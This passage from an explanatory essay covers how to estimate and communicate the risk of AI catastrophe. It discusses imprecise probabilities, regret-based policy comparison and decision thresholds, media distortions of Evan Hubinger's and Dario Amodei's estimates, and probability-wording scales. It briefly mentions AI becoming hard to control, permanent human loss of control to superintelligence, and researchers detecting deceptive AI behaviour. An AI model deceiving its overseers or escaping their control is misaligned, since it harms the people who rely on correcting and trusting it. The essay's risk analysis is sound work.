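| Use the single estimate, 2.7% | No precaution |
| Minimise the worst expected loss in the range | Precaution |
| Accept any option that is best for some probability in the range | Either |

The cautious rule in the second row depends entirely on the top of the range. If that were 3% instead of 7.5%, following the rule would mean rejecting the precaution. The forecaster has therefore replaced one hard-to-justify number with another. The permissive rule avoids this problem but offers no guidance in the cases where she needs it.

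Very wide ranges also make it impossible to learn from evidence. If a forecaster starts with every probability between 0 and 100%, evidence that triples the odds of catastrophe will triple them for each probability in the range, but the range will still run from 0 to 100%.

The philosopher Adam Elga objects to imprecise probabilities with an example. Someone offers you two bets on the same event, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your range for the event is 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in that range, so the cautious rule rejects both when you consider them one at a time. A defender can reply that you should consider the bets together. That works for two bets, but a government can't easily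 treat all of its future decisions about AI as one package.

### Policies for many possible futures

Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. RAND's Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making for these cases. Analysts start with a few possible policies and test each one by computer under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, revise it to fix the failures, and test it again.

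They often compare policies by regret, which is the difference between a policy's result in some future and the best result that any available policy could have achieved there. Here is a tiny made-up example with only two futures:

| Policy | Loss if AI is easy to control | Loss if AI is hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Test new models, with the power to pause | 2 | 15 | 5 |
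| Halt development now | 20 | 10 | 20 |

In hindsight, some other policy is always better than testing, but never by much. With these losses, testing has the lowest expected loss if the chance that AI is hard to control is between 5.4% and 78%. People whose estimates of P(doom) differ by a factor of ten could therefore still agree on testing.

But the result depends on which futures and policies the analysts include. If they add a future in which testing gives everyone false confidence, testing may look much worse. Deciding whether that future is realistic enough to include is itself a judgement about probability.

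Narayanan and Kapoor do without numbers. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and prioritises reducing uncertainty and building resilience. Shin's (2025) summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, describes the resulting policies as safeguards where people use AI, separate rules for each sector, and stronger institutions. According to a later essay from the Institute, the danger of misuse does depend on whether a given capability helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers don't have to wait for large organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers less protection against them. Anyone deciding how much to spend on resilience has to judge how serious that danger is, even if they never write down a percentage.

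*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* goes further and drops expected value. Instead, people would propose actions, criticise and improve them, and choose the one that best survives criticism. More important decisions would get more rounds. This works well for finding flaws in a policy, but it is less helpful for choosing between two policies that survive when one protects against a danger that may not exist.

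### How much precision a decision needs

For some decisions, the level of risk doesn't matter. Suppose a safety project would cut the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

0.001 × 10% × 8.3 billion = 830,000,

whether the risk falls from 2% to 1.9% or from 10% to 9.9%. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, does the same sum for extinction and gets more than eight million lives. Gowers, a mathematician, joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety even though he doesn't know how worried to be.

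The level of risk matters if a project removes a fixed share of it. A project that removes a twentieth would prevent 830,000 expected deaths if the risk is 2%, and 4.15 million if it is 10%. But either figure may be far more than enough to justify the project's cost.

Other decisions depend only on whether the probability exceeds some minimum. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* holds that precautions are urgent if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. This condition is easier to meet than a 1% chance of catastrophe, because the technology might arrive and do no harm.

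A forecaster can find out how much precision she needs by calculating the risk at which a decision would change. If a policy removes a share s of the risk, and its costs are as bad as C deaths, it is worth adopting when the risk is above

C / (s × 830 million).

| Made-up policy | Cost, in equivalent deaths | Share of the risk removed | Worth adopting above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests | 100,000 | 10% | 0.12% |
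| Ten-year halt | 20 million | 50% | 4.8% |
| Permanent ban | 100 million | 80% | 15% |

Her range of 1.0% to 7.5% is easily precise enough to show that the tests are worthwhile and the ban is not, but it can't settle whether to halt for ten years. LEAP's median expert, at 2%, would reject the halt, while the 2022 tournament's median AI expert, at 5%, would narrowly accept it. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right to worry most about drastic policies, since relying on a badly founded number can do the most damage there. But discarding the number wouldn't make the choice easier, because people would still have to decide whether reducing the risk was worth delaying medicine by ten years.

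The probability is only one of three uncertain inputs in the table. If the halt removed 20% of the risk instead of 50%, the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 12%, and her whole range would count against the halt. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the same problem as Christiano, that nobody can clearly define a world without safety work, and concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless for policy. That seems too pessimistic, because a government only needs to compare the risk with and without the policy it is considering. But for the ten-year halt, this difference may well be harder to estimate than the overall risk, and forecasters rarely publish it.

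## How to communicate the estimate

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes the rest of his posts, in which he said he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from AI that improves itself.

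Hubinger's short sentence gives an event (nobody survives), a deadline (September 2036) and a source (his own opinion). It doesn't show how firm the number is, and ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%. Within days, journalists had changed or dropped most of these details.

### How reporters changed Hubinger's figure

News coverage distorted the estimate's deadline more than any other part. The headline of 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaces both the number and the date with "soon". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in the text, but above it has "within the decade", which many readers would take to mean by about 2030. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later describes his figure as the chance that AI destroys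 us "by 2030". She may have confused his deadline with Coxon's "by the end of the decade", which Fortune (2026) and others printed close to Hubinger's estimate.

A 10% risk over ten years is much lower than a 10% risk by the end of 2030. At a constant yearly rate, the first implies a risk of only 4.4% by the end of 2030, and the second implies about 22% over the full ten years.

The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omits the deadline and applies the probability to what AI "could" do. A reader might think the researcher, Hubinger, gives a 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which is a much weaker claim. His own wording is partly the cause, because the "it" in his post refers back to a sentence containing "could".

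GDN Online and MyJoyOnline published nearly identical reports, but only GDN Online wrote that Hubinger "believes" there is such a chance. Without that word, he seems to be warning of an established fact. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* did better, explaining that the figure was his personal view and that Anthropic had not officially adopted it.

News reports can also add or drop qualifiers. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, drops "more than" from Hubinger's estimate, and the article's summary adds "without proper safeguards". Hubinger did not include that condition, so readers of the summary would mistake his overall forecast for a conditional one.

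According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and that most people could die if that happens. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted "Most people could die" without the "if".

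### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much vaguer estimate when an interviewer asked for his P(doom) in September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He didn't define either outcome or give a date. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for anything in between, so he probably didn't mean them as exact forecasts.

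News outlets supplied the missing definition. Axios defined P(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central linked the 25% to job losses and security risks, but also wrote of AI "dooming us all".

Even the Forecasting Research Institute, in its announcement of AIRO, wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction "within the next few decades", and linked to the Axios report. It contrasted this with the 2% chance that LEAP's experts gave to an AI catastrophe by 2050. Amodei may well be more worried than those experts, but his answer doesn't establish that, because it was about things going really badly, which he might take to include a permanent dictatorship. He had earlier told Fortune (2023) that there was "maybe 10%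 or 20%" risk that "this will go wrong", which is no easier to compare with a forecast of mass deaths.

| | Hubinger | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Deadline | September 2036 | None |
| Source | Personal opinion | Personal opinion |
| Firmness | "More than 10%", with no upper limit | Not stated |

People who give an estimate most often leave out how firm it is. Geoffrey Hinton is an exception. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he puts the risk at 10–20% and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios also notes that, inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside are more likely to hear it as a measured failure rate.

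### What readers take from words

Using words instead of numbers could avoid false precision, but readers may interpret the words differently. Chivers reports that Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader could take this to mean 2% by 2030 and another 30% by next summer.

People can agree on the wording of an estimate while disagreeing about the probability. In 1951, the CIA's office of estimates warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who ran the office, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

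Defining probability words in advance helps readers less than printing the numerical range beside them. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0–10% and "very likely" as 90–100%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probabilities they conveyed. Some saw only the words, some could also look up the definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each word. People interpreted the same words very differently, partly in line with their politics and their views on climate change, and their answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range in the sentence brought their interpretations closer to the definitions and reduced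 the influence of ideology.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. This suggests that calling a 2.7% risk of AI catastrophe "very unlikely" would lead many readers to think the risk is a good deal higher. A footnote defining the term would not be enough, so the number belongs in the same sentence as the term.

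### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out a range because they fear that people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments and one on the BBC News website that tested this, with 5,780 participants in total. Readers saw a figure such as the unemployment rate alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

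In experiments, readers noticed the stated uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly because of verbal warnings. A range may suggest careful measurement, while a vague hedge gives readers a reason to doubt without telling them how much. However, the experiments mostly concerned measurable facts such as the unemployment rate, for which a range of 3.7–4.1% has a clear meaning. A range around the probability of a unique event has no such clear meaning.

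Forecasters also seem to keep more of their credibility after an improbable event if they gave its probability in numbers. In *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019), Jenkins, Harris and Lark showed people forecasts of events that then took place. The forecaster's credibility suffered least when the forecast was numerical, whether a single figure or a range.

There is less evidence on AI risk itself. Shendruk argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with three experiments on 10,800 people. Those who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about such risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments varied the story people read, but not how it stated a probability, so we still largely have to guess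 from research on climate and economics how readers would interpret "a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050".

### Three things a range can mean

When a forecaster writes "2.7% (1–7.5%)", the range could be any of three things.

A range given with the estimate could be the spread between forecasters, such as the 1.5% to 7.5% from AIRO's four models. This spread measures disagreement, and it can be narrow even if every forecaster is very unsure, because they may all have read the same arguments.

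It could instead be one person's uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a view of AI on which the risk is 0.5%, and a 20% chance to a view on which it is 11.5%. Her probability is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 11.5% = 2.7%,

and her range across models is 0.5% to 11.5%. If five colleagues share both her models and her weights, the spread between them is zero.

The third meaning is how far she expects her estimate to move by some later date. Suppose she will learn next year whether researchers have found a certain kind of deceptive behaviour in AI. She thinks they have a 60% chance of finding it if the pessimistic view is right and a 30% chance if the optimistic view is. By Bayes' theorem, finding it would raise her estimate to 4.2%, and not finding it would lower it to 1.9%. That range for next year's estimate is much narrower than her range across models,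 because one year's evidence can't show which model is right.

These future estimates have to average out to her present one, because if she expected her estimate to rise on average, she should already have raised it. She gives the finding a 36% chance, so the average is 0.36 × 4.17% + 0.64 × 1.875% = 2.7%.

Readers who mistake one kind of range for another can draw badly wrong conclusions. Someone who takes 1.9–4.2% for the range across models, for example, would think the forecaster has ruled out a risk of 10%, even though she gives a 20% chance to a view on which the risk is above 10%.

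### A precise number or a range

Gregory Lewis's *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020) proposes giving a precise best estimate and reporting separately how much it is likely to change. The forecaster above could write "2.7%, and I expect a year's evidence to move it by about one percentage point". This tells readers both the number she would act on and how uncertain she is about it. If she wrote "somewhere between 1% and 10%" instead, readers couldn't tell whether her best estimate was 2% or 8%.

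Some evidence suggests that precision is worth keeping. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into a few broad categories like those intelligence analysts use. This made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Rounding is particularly damaging for small probabilities. Rounded to the nearest 5%, an estimate of 2.7% becomes 5% and one of 2.4% becomes zero.

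But it is easy to mistake a resilient estimate for a reliable one. A forecaster may expect her estimate to stay the same only because she expects nothing informative to happen for years. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics and worried experts barely changed their estimates after eight weeks of argument, though at least one group must have been far from the truth. A forecaster also has to predict her own changes of mind, which she may not be good at.

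The case for a range is that most readers will never reach the sentence about resilience. Given only "2.7%", they will assume somebody measured it, which is close to Shendruk's complaint about Hubinger's 10%. A range shows at a glance that other assumptions give other answers. It also lets a government check whether its decision would be the same at both ends. But readers can pick whichever end suits them, and a journalist can turn "1–7.5%" into "up to 7.5%".

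For AI catastrophe, it makes sense to give a central number rounded from 2.7% to "about 3%", a range labeled with what it covers, and a sentence on how far the number might move. The second digit is useful in the forecaster's own records, where she may want to track small changes, but it doesn't help a reader when the range is so wide.

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The IPCC and the intelligence agencies both separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. Their likelihood terms don't match:

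| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Remote chance | – | 1–5% | 0–5% |

The IPCC's categories overlap, so a climate scientist can call a 2.7% risk "unlikely", though the closest term is "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). American intelligence analysts use "unlikely" only for much higher probabilities. The British scale leaves gaps between its categories, so a 7.5% risk has no official name.

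IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding on a five-level scale, from very low to very high. They base it on the evidence, which they rate as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between sources, which they rate as low, medium or high. A likelihood term in an IPCC report implies high or very high confidence unless they indicate otherwise. American intelligence analysts rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, according to the quality of their sources and reasoning. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse "we have low confidence that X will happen" with "X probably won't happen".

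This approach suits an estimate for 2050. The likelihood is about 3%, and confidence is low because, by the IPCC's standards, the evidence is limited and agreement is low. Under the IPCC's default, leaving out the confidence level would imply that the forecaster was sure of the 3%. But "low confidence" is vague. It could mean that the true risk might easily be 10%, or that it might easily be 0.01%. A labelled range is more informative, so the confidence level is best used alongside one.

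### Making small probabilities understandable

People often find frequencies easier to understand than percentages, so an estimate of 2.7% can be given as 27 in 1,000. But the denominator can change how large a risk seems. In *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi found that people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, though the second risk is almost twice as high. Anyone comparing several risks should use the same denominator for all of them, such as 27 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 37 and 1 in 200.

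Readers also need to know what the percentage is a percentage of. For *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked people in five cities what such a forecast meant. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Someone could similarly take a 2.7% risk of catastrophe to mean that 2.7% of people will die. The forecaster can prevent this by writing that, of 1,000 futures that look equally plausible today, about 27 contain a catastrophe.

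Comparisons with familiar risks are memorable but easy to get wrong. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This conveys how little risk people accept in aviation, but it makes a risk spread over ten years feel like the risk of a single flight. TechRadar compared Amodei's 25% with a car that might explode every time it starts. A car with a 25% risk at each start would have a 94% chance of exploding within ten starts, but Amodei's 25% covers the whole future of AI. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared Hubinger's figure with a football team's chance of reaching the playoffs. This conveys the size of the number, but Hubinger's figure, unlike a team's odds, can't be based on many past seasons.

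Road accidents show how much depends on choosing the same period and the same kind of risk. They kill about 1.19 million people a year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization, or 0.014% of humanity. Here are three ways to set that against a 2.7% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2050:

| Comparison | Road accidents | AI catastrophe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of road risk, 24 years of AI risk | 0.014% | 2.7% | AI about 190 times higher |
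| Both over 24 years | 0.34% | 2.7% | AI about 8 times higher |
| An average person's chance of dying, over 24 years | 0.34% | 0.27% | AI slightly lower |

The first row compares risks over different periods. The second compares one person's chance of dying with the chance of an event that most people would survive. The third is the fairest, but its 0.27% assumes that a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the lowest toll that counts as one, and would be ten times higher if everyone died. Even this comparison doesn't show that road deaths happen steadily while the rest of society carries on, whereas a catastrophe would kill at least 830 million people within a few years and might leave the survivors without food, hospitals or a government.

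### A bad statement rewritten

Suppose the forecaster who reached 2.7% by combining the methods reads this summary of her work:

> Experts warn there is up to a 7.5% chance that AI could wipe us out by 2050.

She could replace it with this:

> I think there is about a 3% chance (3 in 100) of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050. By a catastrophe I mean that, within a five-year period, AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. I count deaths from weapons that people couldn't have made without AI, but not deaths from wars over AI fought with existing weapons. The estimate is my own judgement, and I gave two thirds of the weight to forecasts by experts, superforecasters and AI models. It allows for the safety measures I expect people to take. Other assumptions I find reasonable would give estimates from 1% to 7.5%. My confidence is low,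 and I expect a year's evidence to move the estimate by about one percentage point.

| In the bad version | What is wrong | What she changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts warn" | One person made the estimate | She calls it her own judgement and names the kinds of forecast she used |
| "up to a 7.5% chance" | It gives only the top of the range | She gives the central figure first and explains what the range covers |
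| "could" | It confuses what AI is able to do with what will happen | She gives the chance that the deaths occur |
| "wipe us out" | It describes extinction | She gives the actual threshold and explains which cases count |
| "by 2050" | It could mean the start or the end of the year | She writes "by the end of 2050" |
| No mention of safety measures | Readers may think 3% is the risk if nobody does anything | She states that the figure includes the measures she expects |
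| No mention of firmness | Readers can't tell a guess from a measurement | She gives her confidence and how far the estimate might move |

Journalists will rarely print all of that, so she should also write the sentence she most wants them to use: "One forecaster puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050 at about 3%, and says reasonable estimates run from 1% to 7.5%."
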